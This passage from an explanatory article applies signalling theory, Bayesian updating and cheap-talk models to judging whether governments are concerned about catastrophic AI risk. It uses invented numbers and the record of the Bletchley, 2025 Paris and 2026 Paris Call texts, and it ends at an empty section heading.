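# Signalling theory and how to judge whether a state is concerned about catastrophic AI risk

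## How can anyone infer what a government believes about AI danger?

Signalling theory is the study of how people infer something hidden about another party from what that party says and does, when the party may have reasons to mislead them. Economists developed it in the 1970s for markets in which one side knows more than the other, and international relations scholars adopted it to study threats, promises and alliances between states. A newer use concerns catastrophic AI risk, the risk of mass harm from advanced AI through misuse, accident or loss of human control. Governments have said that such a catastrophe is possible, and some have acted in the name of preventing one, but outsiders cannot see what the officials involved believe. Outsiders often want to know, because a state deciding whether to slow its own AI development, or to negotiate limits with a rival, will choose differently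 if it thinks the rival is worried too.

### The signalling game

In the basic model, a receiver tries to learn a hidden characteristic of a sender, called the sender's type. The sender is a state, and the receiver is another state or an observer interpreting its words or acts. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026), a paper on how the United States might reassure its rivals about powerful AI, describes a state's type as its set of unobserved characteristics and focuses on how far the United States would want to exploit overwhelming power. For catastrophic AI risk, the type is whether the sender is concerned about that risk.

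The receiver starts with a prior, its probability that the sender is concerned before it has seen anything new. The sender, which knows its own type, then makes a statement or takes an action. The receiver observes this signal and moves to a posterior, its revised probability. It then acts on the posterior, perhaps by slowing its own AI programme, offering a treaty, or carrying on as before. Because the sender cares what the receiver does, it has a reason to influence the receiver's belief.

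The Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 posed the same problem. Just Security's *The Path to War is Paved with Obscure Intentions* quotes military scholars who say President Kennedy's central question was how far the Soviet Union was willing to go, not whether there were nuclear-capable missiles in Cuba. A spy plane could photograph missiles, but Kennedy had to infer Soviet resolve from Soviet conduct.

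Concern about AI, like resolve, cannot be observed directly. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023), which deals with AI companies rather than states, says plainly that nobody can detect intentions. An observer can, however, look for conduct that would be difficult to produce without the intention.

The model simplifies in at least two ways. It has only two types of state, although concern comes in degrees. It also treats a state as a single actor, when in fact officials disagree and get replaced. Patell and Guest point out that the standard models hold a state's type fixed, whereas a real state's type can change sharply as decision-makers leave office or change their minds. A well-founded estimate of a government's concern can therefore go out of date after one election or purge.

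### Concern, cooperation and control

Concern is the weight a government's decision-makers give to catastrophic AI risk when they choose policy. It requires a belief that AI could be catastrophic, but the belief is not enough. A minister who privately puts the chance of disaster at one in ten, but never lets that estimate affect a budget, is not concerned in this sense.

People often confuse concern about AI danger with willingness to cooperate with rivals, but a government can have either without the other. A government may be so frightened of advanced AI that it resolves to build the technology first, because it trusts nobody else to handle it. Another may think the talk of catastrophe is overblown but sign an AI safety agreement in return for trade concessions. An observer who judges concern by signatures will wrongly rank the second government as more concerned than the first. Scholars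 use the term "costly reassurance" for showing benign intentions by taking a risk that a hostile state would not take, and a state could do this without any concern about AI.

A government may be concerned about AI but unable to restrain its own developers. CSET, a research centre on technology and security at Georgetown University, notes in a brief on signalling and AI that private companies lead much of the innovation, and that their incentives may differ from those of the state where they are headquartered. A concerned government may lack the legal powers, expertise or votes to hold these companies back, and its inaction then looks like indifference from abroad. Conversely, when a state with tight control over its technology companies blocks the release of a model because it gives politically awkward answers, foreign observers may attribute the decision to fear of catastrophe.

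Observers also tend to treat a government and the companies on its territory as a single actor. Patell and Guest cite research finding that when Chinese military researchers interpreted AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's superhuman program for the board game Go, they consistently linked the company's capabilities to American state power. This can be reasonable, because a government can buy what its companies build or work more closely with them later. But it also means that one reckless laboratory can make foreigners think its government is less concerned about AI danger, even if no official was involved. Before treating any act as evidence of a government's concern, an observer has to establish who decided on it and what alternatives they had.

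### Why a government might misstate its concern

Governments have reasons both to overstate and to understate their concern about AI danger, so we can't rely on their statements alone and need a theory to infer what they believe.

If the leading state in AI slows down, a state that is behind narrows the gap, whether or not AI is dangerous. Warning of catastrophe is an easy way for the trailing state to press for that slowdown, and officials who regard the whole subject as science fiction can do it as fluently as officials who are deeply worried about it.

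A state that is ahead faces the opposite temptation, to play down the danger. If it admits that its best systems might escape human control, it invites demands for inspections and pauses that could make it lose the lead. The admission may also frighten its rivals. Patell and Guest argue that adversaries may become more likely to take extreme preventive action against the United States if they come to see American AI development as a severe enough threat. They give this as a reason for the United States to demonstrate restraint, but it is equally a reason for a leading state to sound unconcerned about how powerful its systems are.

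A government that looks responsible gains diplomatic standing and gets to host conferences and help write the rules, so even an unconcerned one may talk as if it were worried. Negotiations can create the opposite incentive. A government that badly wants a mutual limit on AI development will get worse terms if the other side knows how badly, so a frightened government may try to appear unconcerned.

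A lagging state's warning about AI danger may be sincere even though the state has a motive to exaggerate. Concerned and bluffing states both want the leader to slow down and will use much the same words, so the warning does little to tell them apart. Quek (2020) makes the general point in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* that a person cannot credibly signal private information when others know that she has an incentive to bluff. The problem is worst for cheap talk, a message that requires no sacrifice to send, binds no one and gives the receiver nothing to check.

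The receiver of a signal may not be its intended audience. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* observes that when a company adopts ethical principles, the document can belong to several signalling games at once, and that it may work in some of them while being useless as a signal of how the company will behave. A national AI safety strategy could likewise be aimed mostly at voters or investors rather than at the foreign analysts who study it for evidence of concern.

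### A signal has to cost one type more than the other

In *Job Market Signaling* (1973), the economist Michael Spence found a solution to the bluffing problem in a model of hiring, where an employer cannot see how productive applicants are before hiring them. Applicants in Group I do work worth 1 to the employer, and those in Group II do work worth 2. Education doesn't make either group more productive in the model, but *y* units of it cost a Group I applicant *y*, counting both money and effort, and cost a Group II applicant only *y*/2.

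Suppose the employer believes that anyone with at least *y*\* units of education belongs to Group II, and pays such people 2 and everyone else 1. Applicants then have no reason to acquire any amount other than zero or exactly *y*\*. Anyone with no education earns 1. With *y*\* units, a Group I applicant nets 2 − *y*\*, which is worse than 1 if *y*\* is above 1, while a Group II applicant nets 2 − *y*\*/2, which is better than 1 if *y*\* is below 2. So with any threshold between 1 and 2, only Group II acquires the education, and the employer's belief proves correct. Game theorists call this a separating equilibrium, because the types behave differently, as opposed to a pooling equilibrium, in which they behave alike.

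Education sorts the applicants only when the threshold is high enough to deter Group I but low enough to be worthwhile for Group II, so the arithmetic does not support the lesson people often draw, that a signal must be expensive. At a threshold of 3, a Group II applicant would net 0.5 with education and 1 without it, so nobody acquires it and the employer learns nothing. At 0.5, even a Group I applicant nets 1.5 with education, so both groups acquire it and the employer again learns nothing. Within the range that works, raising the threshold from 1.1 to 1.9 cuts Group II's net pay from 1.45 to 1.05 without sorting the applicants any better.

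Education can work as a signal here only because its cost differs between the groups, *y* for one and *y*/2 for the other. If it cost both groups the same, they would make the same choices, however high the cost. Spence's condition is that the cost of the signal must be negatively correlated with the hidden quality, so that the signal costs better applicants less. He adds that this condition is necessary but not sufficient, because a level of the signal in the right range must also be available. If applicants could acquire only one unit of education or three, one would not distinguish Group II and three would cost it too much. Governments often face a similar problem, with few options between a speech and a moratorium.

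A safety measure is a smaller net loss for a concerned government, mostly because the government gets something it wants in return. Suppose, using invented numbers, that any government that delays a powerful new model by six months loses 10 units of growth and prestige. A concerned government values the reduction in risk at 6, and an unconcerned one values it at 1. The delay is then a net loss of 4 for the first and 9 for the second, so seeing a government accept it is some evidence that the government is concerned. Now suppose a government spends the same 10 units on a lavish summit that neither type expects to reduce any risk. The net loss is 10 for both, so an observer can infer that the host could afford the summit but not whether it is concerned.

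Spence also notes that a characteristic can be informative for some kinds of job and not for others, since its cost may be correlated with one ability and unrelated to another. Similarly, an act may distinguish states that want good relations from states that do not, without showing whether they are concerned about AI. Spence adds that if education is too productive relative to its cost, everyone will invest in it heavily and it may stop working as a signal. A safety measure that also makes AI products sell better has the same problem, because even an unconcerned government would back it for the sales.

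In Spence's model, the employer learns how productive each person is some time after hiring them, and corrects any mistaken belief about what education indicates. Foreign observers never find out how concerned a government was, so a mistaken rule for judging its concern can survive for years.

Quek traces the idea from Spence to the political scientist James Fearon, who in 1997 applied it to states that want to show their resolve in a crisis. A resolved state can distinguish itself by sending a signal whose costs an unresolved state would be unlikely to accept. The same reasoning applies to concern about AI, as long as the signal is more costly for an unconcerned state than for a concerned one.

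### Signals and indices

Three years before Spence's article, the political scientist Robert Jervis drew a distinction that helps with another kind of evidence. According to Snyder's survey of his career, *Robert Jervis* (2000), Jervis's *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970) separated signals of intention that an actor can send "on the cheap" from indices, which are too costly or too integral to the actor's make-up to fake. Snyder equates the two with what later scholars call cheap talk and costly signals.

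That equation can cause confusion, because Spence borrowed Jervis's two words but defined them differently. For Spence, a signal is an observable characteristic that a person can alter, such as education, and an index is one that the person cannot alter, such as age. Education is therefore a costly signal in his scheme, not an index. He treats home ownership as a middle case. People can choose to buy a house, but hardly anyone would do so just to impress a lender, so in the loan market it works as an index.

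For judging governments, it is useful to define an index broadly, as evidence that the sender did not produce for the receiver or could not easily fake. A minister's speech at an international summit is a signal, while a leaked internal memo in which the same minister asks for money to test AI models for dangerous capabilities is an index. So is a ministry's habit of promoting or sidelining the people who work on the subject. Officials do these things for their own purposes and seldom consider what foreigners might conclude.

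Indices can be manipulated. Once officials know that foreigners are reading their internal documents, they can write documents for foreigners to read, so a convenient leak deserves some suspicion. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* treats fakeability as a continuum, with some evidence tied more closely than other evidence to the fact behind it. The paper suggests that a signal that could in theory be faked can still be credible if it is costly to send, provided that the cost does not weigh too heavily on honest senders. A budget line that lasts ten years is harder to fake than a memo, which is harder to fake than a speech.

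### How far should a signal move belief?

A receiver can quantify this inference with Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence. To apply it, the receiver needs the prior probability that the government is concerned, the probability that a concerned government would send the signal, and the probability that an unconcerned one would.

posterior = (prior × probability if concerned) ÷ [(prior × probability if concerned) + ((1 − prior) × probability if unconcerned)]

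Suppose a receiver starts with a 0.4 probability that a government is concerned about catastrophic AI risk. Out of 1,000 such governments, 400 would be concerned and 600 would not. Suppose also that 95% of the concerned governments would make a public statement about the dangers of AI, and that 85% of the unconcerned ones would do the same to improve their standing or slow a rival. Then 380 concerned governments and 510 unconcerned ones would make the statement, so hearing it raises the receiver's probability from 0.4 to 380/890, or about 0.43.

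Now suppose that 80% of concerned governments would take some costly action and only 20% of unconcerned ones would. Then 320 concerned governments and 120 unconcerned ones would take it, and the probability that a government taking it is concerned rises to about 0.73. These percentages are illustrative. Nobody has measured the real ones, and measuring them would require knowing which governments are concerned, which is what we are trying to infer.

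The likelihood ratio is the probability that a concerned state would make a given statement or take a given action, divided by the probability that an unconcerned state would do the same.

| Evidence | If concerned | If unconcerned | Likelihood ratio | Posterior if it occurs | Posterior if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public statement | 95% | 85% | 1.12 | 0.43 | 0.18 |
| Costly act | 80% | 20% | 4 | 0.73 | 0.14 |

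Making the statement is almost no evidence that a government is concerned, but the last column shows that not making it lowers the probability from 0.4 to 0.18. Silence is informative here because almost every government would make the statement. It is less informative when the sender leads in AI, since a concerned leading state may keep quiet for the reasons given earlier. If 40% of concerned leading states and 50% of unconcerned ones would stay silent, silence lowers the probability only from 0.4 to about 0.35. The percentages apply to a kind of sender in a particular situation, and a receiver who carries them over from one state to another will make errors.

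Repeating a statement adds less evidence than it seems to. Ten statements, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.12, would together raise the probability from 0.4 to about 0.67, but only if each were independent evidence. If ten officials read out the same approved paragraph, that counts as one statement.

The conclusion also depends on the prior, and reasonable people start from different ones. If one observer starts with a 0.7 probability that the government is concerned and another starts with 0.1, seeing the costly act raises their estimates to about 0.90 and 0.31. Both move in the right direction, but they still disagree.

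Observers of China also disagree about which of its signals are credible. Yoder (2020), in *How credible are China's foreign policy signals?*, describes two camps in the debate over China's intentions in general. "China optimists" treat its cooperative signals as credible and dismiss its uncooperative behaviour as unrepresentative, while "China pessimists" treat the cooperative signals as misrepresentation and concentrate on the assertive behaviour. The camps differ both in their priors and in the likelihood ratios they assign to the same events. An observer who thinks a hostile China would make a given gesture just as readily as a friendly one has set the ratio at 1, so no number of such gestures will change that observer's mind. Yoder attributes the disagreement to a lack of systematic criteria for judging which signals are credible. Without them, each camp can choose ratios that suit the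 conclusion it started with.

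## When does an act tell concerned and unconcerned governments apart?

An observer can derive likelihood ratios, rather than guess them, by working out what each type of government would choose, given what it would give up by acting, what the act would achieve and how observers would interpret it. Game theorists do this by looking for an equilibrium, which is a set of choices and beliefs in which neither type would gain by behaving differently and the observer's beliefs match what each type does.

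In a separating equilibrium, like the one in Spence's hiring model, concerned and unconcerned governments act differently, so one observation tells the receiver which type it faces. In a pooling equilibrium, both types act the same way and the receiver keeps its prior. In the typical case of partial pooling, also known as semi-separation, concerned governments always act and unconcerned ones sometimes imitate them, so the act raises the receiver's belief that a government is concerned without making the receiver certain.

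### A model of a safety measure

The numbers in this illustrative model are invented. A government that adopts a safety measure, such as compulsory testing of powerful AI models before release, gives up *k* in growth and political effort. The measure also reduces the danger the government perceives, which is worth 5 to a concerned government and 1 to an unconcerned one. A reputation for concern brings diplomatic rewards worth *B* times the probability the receiver assigns to the government being concerned. Let *B* be 4 and let that probability be 0.5 before the receiver sees whether the government adopts the measure.

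If both types adopt the measure, the receiver learns nothing, so its belief stays at 0.5 and the reputation is worth 2. An unconcerned government nets 1 − *k* + 2, or 3 − *k*. We assume for now that the receiver would take inaction as proof of unconcern, so holding back earns nothing. The unconcerned government will therefore adopt the measure if *k* is at most 3. A concerned government nets 7 − *k* and adopts it too.

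If only concerned governments adopt the measure, the receiver's belief after seeing it is 1 and the reputation is worth 4. An unconcerned government would net 5 − *k* by imitating them, so it gains nothing by imitating once *k* passes 5. A concerned government nets 9 − *k*, so it adopts the measure as long as *k* is no more than 9, and above that neither type adopts it.

When *k* is between 3 and 5, neither pattern is stable. If every unconcerned government imitated, the measure would earn too little reputation to make imitating worthwhile, but if none did, it would earn enough. In equilibrium, just enough of them imitate that imitating leaves them neither better nor worse off. At *k* = 4 that requires 1 − 4 + 4 × belief = 0, so the belief must be 0.75. When a share *q* of unconcerned governments imitate, the belief after the act is 1/(1 + *q*), which equals 0.75 when *q* is one third. Out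 of 1,000 governments, half of them concerned, all 500 concerned ones and about 167 unconcerned ones would adopt the measure, so about 75% of adopters would be concerned. Governments need not choose at random for this to happen, because the one-third share can describe a population of unconcerned governments whose circumstances differ slightly.

| Cost of the measure | Concerned government | Unconcerned government | Belief after the act | Belief after inaction |
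|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 3 | Acts | Acts | 0.5 | 0 (never seen) |
| 4 | Acts | Acts one time in three | 0.75 | 0 |
| Between 5 and 9 | Acts | Does not act | 1 | 0 |
| Above 9 | Does not act | Does not act | Never seen | 0.5 |

Every government adopts a measure that costs 2, so adopting it is no evidence of concern. If a measure costs 12, even a frightened government would reject it. Observers often mistake such a rejection for evidence of unconcern, I suspect because they judge the cost by what the measure would cost their own country. The cost also includes whatever a distrusted rival would gain from the delay, which can be the largest part of it.

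### Beliefs about unexpected acts

At some costs the model has more than one equilibrium. Which one holds depends on what the receiver would believe after seeing an act that neither type takes in equilibrium. Bayes' rule cannot determine this belief, because it would require dividing by the act's probability, which is zero.

Suppose the measure has a cost of 6, neither type adopts it, and nobody expects them to. Each type's reputation is then worth 2. A concerned government that adopted the measure anyway would net 5 − 6 + 4 × belief, which exceeds 2 only if the receiver's belief that it is concerned rises above 0.75. A sufficiently sceptical receiver could therefore deter a concerned government from showing its concern.

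That scepticism is hard to justify. An unconcerned government that adopted the measure would net −1 even if the receiver were completely convinced, compared with the 2 it gets by doing nothing. A concerned government could get as much as 3. Since only a concerned government could gain from adopting the measure, a receiver who works this out will believe that a government that adopts it is concerned, and universal inaction breaks down. Game theorists call this reasoning the intuitive criterion. In this model, it rules out universal inaction whenever the cost is between 3 and 7.

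The same reasoning supports the assumption behind the top row of the table. At a cost of 2, a concerned government nets 5 by acting and could get at most 4 by holding back, so the receiver has good reason to think that a government that unexpectedly holds back is unconcerned.

At a cost of 8, the criterion does not rule out universal inaction, because a concerned government that acted alone would net at most 1, compared with 2 if it stayed inactive like the rest. Separation is also an equilibrium. If the receiver expects concerned governments to act, a concerned government gets 1 by acting and 0 by not acting. In a third equilibrium, concerned governments act with probability two-thirds. A government with the same fears and costs may therefore act or not, depending on what others expect of it.

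When acting would be this costly, an observer who sees a government do nothing should ask whether anyone had established that a concerned government would act. Nobody has established this for most AI safety measures, because they are too new for governments to have settled expectations about them. Failing to be the first to adopt one is therefore weaker evidence of unconcern than failing to follow a well-known norm.

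### Why larger rewards make acts less informative

For any reward *B*, separation requires a cost between 1 + *B* and 5 + *B*. Doubling the reward to 8 moves the range from 5–9 to 9–13. Three in five unconcerned governments now take a measure costing 6, which used to separate the types, and seeing it raises the receiver's belief that a government is concerned only to 0.625. The more other countries reward a government for seeming worried about AI, the weaker the evidence from any one measure. Patell and Guest see a related difficulty in signals of American restraint: an aggressive state might gain so much from exploiting overwhelming power that it would send a costly reassuring signal and bide its time.

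The range is 4 wide whatever the reward, because its width is the difference between what the measure itself is worth to a concerned government and to an unconcerned one. An act that reduces no risk, like the lavish summit described earlier, has a range of zero width.

The result also depends on the prior. If the prior rises from 0.5 to 0.8, an unconcerned government that adopts a measure costing 4 nets 1 − 4 + 3.2 = 0.2. It therefore always imitates a concerned government, and the receiver's belief stays at 0.8. When observers already assume that a government is concerned, they may learn nothing from its moderately costly acts.

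*International Institutions* (Martin 2010) finds much the same pattern in a model of a state deciding whether to join an institution such as the World Trade Organization. A reliable applicant would gain enough from cooperation to keep the rules, while an unreliable one would break them and accept the penalty. Existing members do not know which type the applicant is. If, to use invented numbers, a reliable state gets 6 from cooperating and an unreliable one gets 3 from cheating after the penalty, then an entry cost between 3 and 6 attracts only reliable states, and one above 6 attracts nobody.

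When the entry cost is below 3, the outcome depends on the members' prior belief about the applicant. If they think it is probably reliable, they cooperate with any state that joins, so unreliable states all join and take advantage of them. If they have doubts, they cooperate only some of the time, and unreliable states join only some of the time. With no entry cost, both types join, so the members can't infer a state's type from its joining. Martin concludes that an institution's designers have to set the entry cost carefully, since too high a cost keeps out reliable states and too low a cost lets in unreliable ones.

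Martin also reviews research on real agreements. Jana von Stein found that Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's treaty, under which states give up certain currency practices, worked as a screen. The states that accepted it were those that could comply easily, and acceptance did little to constrain them further. Yoram Haftel found that foreign investment responded to investment treaties that both countries had ratified, but not to those they had merely signed. Martin takes Haftel's result to mean that the treaties may matter more as commitments than as signals. The result is also a reason not to read much into a signature alone, since investors with money at stake apparently gave it little weight.

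### What signing and refusing reveal

Governments have signed three well-known international texts on AI since 2023. The United States, China and the UK have a record of signing them that looks erratic.

| Text | Treatment of catastrophic risk | China | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Explicit warning of catastrophic harm | Joined | Joined | Joined |
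| Paris summit statement, February 2025 | Marginal; mostly access, ethics and sustainability | Signed | Refused | Refused |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | Explicit mention of loss of control and weapons of mass destruction | Did not sign | Did not sign | Signed, according to the Dutch government |

Anyone who measured concern by counting signatures would have to believe that China was concerned in 2025 and had stopped by 2026.

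The British government hosted the first of these meetings. In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), 28 countries and the European Union acknowledged the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable AI models, whether deliberate or unintentional. They singled out cybersecurity and biotechnology as areas of particular concern. Their commitments were mild. They resolved to cooperate, to study the risks together and to develop their own policies, which they recognised might differ with national circumstances, but they set no deadlines or penalties.

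An unconcerned government could accept all of that without changing what it did, and it got a seat at a prestigious summit. The declaration therefore belongs in the top row of the model, where both types of government act. If a delegation had come to Bletchley and then refused to join, that would have given observers some evidence about its government's concern. But the declaration lists the countries represented at the summit, so a country may be missing simply because it did not attend. New Zealand joined in October 2024, which is little evidence that its government became worried that month.

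The declaration does show that in 2023 neither the US nor the Chinese government thought it too embarrassing or too risky to acknowledge publicly that AI could be catastrophic. That makes the same statement weaker evidence of concern when either government repeats it.

### The 2025 Paris statement

At the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, signatories instead pledged to take an open, inclusive and ethical approach to AI, narrow digital divides and give more attention to sustainability, according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. The organisers noted in the summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) that, as at previous summits, it dealt only with civil uses of AI. Down To Earth's *AI Action Summit* reported that discussion of AI risks had received less priority at the meeting.

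A pledge of this kind would do little to reduce catastrophic risk, so it is worth about as much to an unconcerned government as to a concerned one. The separating range then shrinks to almost nothing, and whether a government signs reveals little about how concerned it is, however politically difficult signing may be.

China gained diplomatically by signing. Cao (2025), in *China pursues AI development benefiting all*, an article in the state-run China Daily, counted 58 signatory countries plus the European Union and the African Union. The article used the American absence to argue that China's Global AI Governance Initiative had become more relevant. This is the kind of diplomatic reward that *B* stands for, and the American refusal probably increased it, because China could present itself as the more responsible power. China would therefore have had good reason to sign even if it had no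 fear of AI catastrophe.

The American refusal is a little more informative, mostly because of the reasons given for it. The BBC reported that Vice President JD Vance warned delegates that too much regulation could kill the industry as it was taking off, and wanted pro-growth policies to come before safety. Those reasons fit an unconcerned government, but they also fit one that fears AI in a rival's hands and thinks international rules would slow its own developers. Either government would have refused to sign a statement about inclusive and ethical AI.

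### The 2026 Paris Call

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of 9 November 2026 is a better test because its text deals directly with catastrophic risk. In the version published as the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), the signatories promise a common framework for evaluating the most advanced models. It would focus on loss of control and on misuse, including for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The signatories also commit to publishing their non-sensitive evaluation results and giving whistleblowers confidential channels. Signatory companies promise to be able to shut down their models, even during training.

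These undertakings are more specific than those made at Bletchley but would still be easy to neglect. Outside testing, for instance, applies only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, noted that the signatories had agreed on no shared risk limits and that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, thought the Call was too weak.

Stanciuc reported that neither the United States nor China, the two countries that matter most, signed the Call, although US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussions. Ten days later the two governments sounded quite different. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) contrasted the American president's hostility to international rules with the Chinese leader's appeal for safety cooperation. But both governments had acted the same way towards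 the Call, so an observer who thinks Beijing is more concerned than Washington needs other evidence.

The burden of signing also varies between countries. Bahrain, Norway and Sierra Leone have few or no companies building frontier models, so commitments to evaluate such models require very little of them. For the United States and China, where most of the leading developers are based, the same commitments could mean disclosure, outside scrutiny and pressure to do more later. If the burden is 1 for Norway and 12 for the United States, in the model's invented units, then Norway signs and the United States does not, whether or not either is concerned. The difference between them comes from their AI industries.

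It isn't obvious that signing would have burdened the United States anywhere near that much, given how loosely the signatories worded the Call. A concerned administration might well have signed it and ignored the inconvenient parts, in which case refusing is some evidence against concern. How strong that evidence is depends on what a concerned American government would have done, and past conduct is a poor guide to that. The United States did join the Bletchley Declaration, but that was a different text under a different president. Either change could explain why it stayed out in 2026.

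### The British refusal

The UK is a useful test of the claim that refusal reveals indifference, because there is other evidence about its concern. When it declined to sign the 2025 statement, it had already hosted the Bletchley summit and was funding a state institute to study and test advanced AI, which is still operating and is now called the AI Security Institute. In the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026), the government promised to share information about frontier AI risks with Canada and to explore joint evaluations. A government indifferent to these risks might run such an institute for prestige, but a concerned government seems more likely to run one.

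The reason British officials gave for refusing suggests concern, if it was sincere. A government spokesperson told the BBC that the statement lacked practical clarity about global governance and did not sufficiently address "harder questions around national security". Baroness Twycross (2025), a minister, repeated this explanation almost word for word in a letter to another member of the House of Lords that July. The letter confirms that this was the official explanation, but it is almost no further evidence that it was the real reason.

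There are reasons to doubt this. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, told the BBC that it was hard to pinpoint what in the statement the government disagreed with. The UK had also accepted earlier summits that dealt only with civil uses of AI, though the Bletchley text did cover biotechnology and cyber risks. President Trump had just decided to impose tariffs on imported steel and aluminium, which gave the UK a reason to avoid annoying the US. Downing Street denied that this had influenced its decision. Queen Mary University of London's *The UK in the AI regulation debate* calls the American explanation convenient and looks for the cause in domestic policy instead, when the government was delaying its own AI bill.

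All of these explanations are compatible with a concerned UK. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an observer starts with a 0.7 probability that the UK is concerned, and thinks a concerned UK would refuse this statement 35% of the time and an unconcerned one 45% of the time. The refusal lowers the probability only to about 0.64. If the statement had contained serious measures against catastrophic risk, a concerned UK might have refused it just 10% of the time. With the unconcerned figure still at 45%, a refusal would then have lowered the probability to about 0.34. A refusal is weaker evidence against concern when the text barely addresses what a concerned government is worried about, because such a government has little to lose by rejecting it.

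The UK said it refused to sign because the text did too little on security, while Vance objected that governments wanted to regulate too much. The list of signatories shows only whether a government signed, so an observer relying on it would have put the UK and the US in the same category.

The Paris Call offered a rough check on these explanations. If the UK refused in 2025 because the text was thin on security, it should have been willing to sign the Call, which covered weapons and loss of control. It should have stayed out again if its reason was to stay in line with Washington, which did not sign. The Dutch government's list, dated 10 November, includes the UK among nine governments. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), issued the day before, lists six governments, not including the UK, but states that the Call remained open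 to new endorsements, so the UK may have joined late. The British account of the meeting, 10 Downing Street's *PM call with President Macron of France* (2026), mentions the institute's expertise and a promise to put AI at the top of the agenda for the UK's G20 presidency in 2027, but does not mention a signature.

If the Dutch list is right, the official explanation fits the British record better than deference to Washington does. But this is only one case, and a new prime minister had taken office in the meantime. Bessent's presence at the talks may also have made signing look less defiant than it would have in 2025.

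## When do a government's words about AI danger carry information?

Governments make speeches about AI far more often than they sign international texts, so speeches make up much of the evidence outsiders have. Most of these speeches are cheap talk, meaning that the words themselves don't change anyone's payoff. In *Cheap Talk*, Farrell and Rabin (1996) argue that such messages can still carry information. The listener's response does affect payoffs, so if speaker and listener want similar enough things, a speaker who misleads the listener is harmed by the listener's mistake.

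In their example, a company must give a new employee, Sally, either a demanding job or an easy one, and only Sally knows how able she is. If her ability is high, she gets a payoff of 2 from the demanding job and 0 from the easy one. If it is low, she gets 0 from the demanding job and 1 from the easy one. What she tells the company doesn't itself affect her payoff, but she will tell the truth because a lie would land her in the wrong job. Now suppose the demanding job pays so well that she gets 2 from it whatever her ability. Talking still doesn't affect her payoff, but she now has a motive to claim high ability whether or not she has it, so the company learns nothing from her claim.

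Two allied governments exchanging information about a dangerous AI model are like Sally in the first case, because each loses if the other misunderstands. A lagging state that warns the leading state about AI is closer to the second case.

Even when Sally has no reason to lie, there is another equilibrium in which the company ignores everything she says, so she has no reason to make her words match her ability. Game theorists call this a babbling equilibrium, and it is always possible. Farrell and Rabin find it implausible among people who share a language, because listeners normally start from the usual meaning of the words and ask why the speaker would want them to believe it. Some observers choose to act like the company in this equilibrium by dismissing every official statement about AI as propaganda.

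### How conflicting interests make words vaguer

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models communication that falls between full honesty and babbling, in which messages carry no information. The sender knows a number, and the receiver acts on its belief about that number. The sender would like the receiver to act as if the number were somewhat different. In equilibrium, the sender reveals only which interval the number lies in, and communication becomes more informative as the two sides' preferences become more similar.

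This example applies to AI the formulas in *Cheap Talk*, a set of MIT lecture slides (Wolitzky 2024). Country A has privately assessed the danger of a new kind of AI on a scale from 0 to 100, with every value equally likely beforehand. Country B will restrict its own AI programme in proportion to how great it believes the danger is. A wants B to act as if the danger were 10 points higher than it is. If B took A's figures literally, A would add 10 to each. If B then learned to subtract 10, A would add 20, so no exact figure is credible.

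A can still credibly use two broad terms, "modest" for anything below 30 and "serious" for anything above. B acts on the average of the range it hears, which is 15 for "modest" and 65 for "serious". If A's assessment is exactly 30, it would like B to act on 40, which is 25 away from both, so A doesn't mind which term it uses. If the assessment is 20, A would like B to act on 30. That is much closer to 15 than to 65, so A says "modest", because "serious" would exaggerate more than it wants to.

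| How far A wants to exaggerate | The most A can credibly convey |
|---|---|
| 0 points | The exact figure |
| 5 points | Three grades, divided at about 13 and 47 |
| 10 points | Two grades, divided at 30 |
| 20 points | Two grades, divided at 10 |
| 25 points or more | Nothing |

When A wants to exaggerate the danger by 10 points, "modest" covers the bottom 30 points of the scale and "serious" covers the top 70, so A's alarming statements are vaguer than its reassuring ones. When a leading state wants to play the danger down by 10 points, "modest" covers the bottom 70 points and "serious" covers the top 30. "Serious" then means 85 on average instead of 65, so the same warning should alarm listeners more when it comes from a state with a motive to reassure them.

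### Offers to slow down

Governments also state their intentions, such as "we will slow down if you do". Farrell and Rabin discuss the game theorist Robert Aumann's objection to such talk. In the example, two hunters, Artemis and Calliope, each choose between hunting stag and hunting rabbits. If both hunt stag, each gets 9, and if both hunt rabbits, each gets 7. If only one hunts stag, she gets 0 and the other gets 8.

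Artemis says that she will hunt stag. If she thinks Calliope believes her, she has good reason to do it, because that gives her 9 instead of 8. But if she plans to hunt rabbits, she still wants Calliope to hunt stag, because that gives her 8 instead of 7. She would make the statement whatever she planned, so Aumann concludes that it carries no information. Calliope should hunt stag only if she is at least seven-eighths sure that Artemis will too, and the statement gives her no reason to be surer.

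A government that wants its rival to slow down is at best in Artemis's position. It may sincerely prefer a mutual slowdown to a race, but it would also gain if the rival alone slowed down. If it would rather race whatever the rival does, its offer to slow down is less trustworthy than Artemis's, because it would break its word even if the rival believed it.

Farrell and Rabin accept that Aumann's argument has force but suspect that talk would still help the hunters considerably in cooperating to catch the stag. They point out that antitrust law discourages competitors from discussing prices, even though an offer of "you cut your output, and I'll cut mine" also fails Aumann's test. They add that such an offer would pass if the collapse of cooperation left a cheat sufficiently worse off than if nobody had ever cooperated. An offer to slow AI development is thus more credible from a government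 that would suffer badly once its rival discovered the deception. Even then, the offer shows only that the government wants a deal, which it may want for reasons other than fear of AI.

### What deters a bluff

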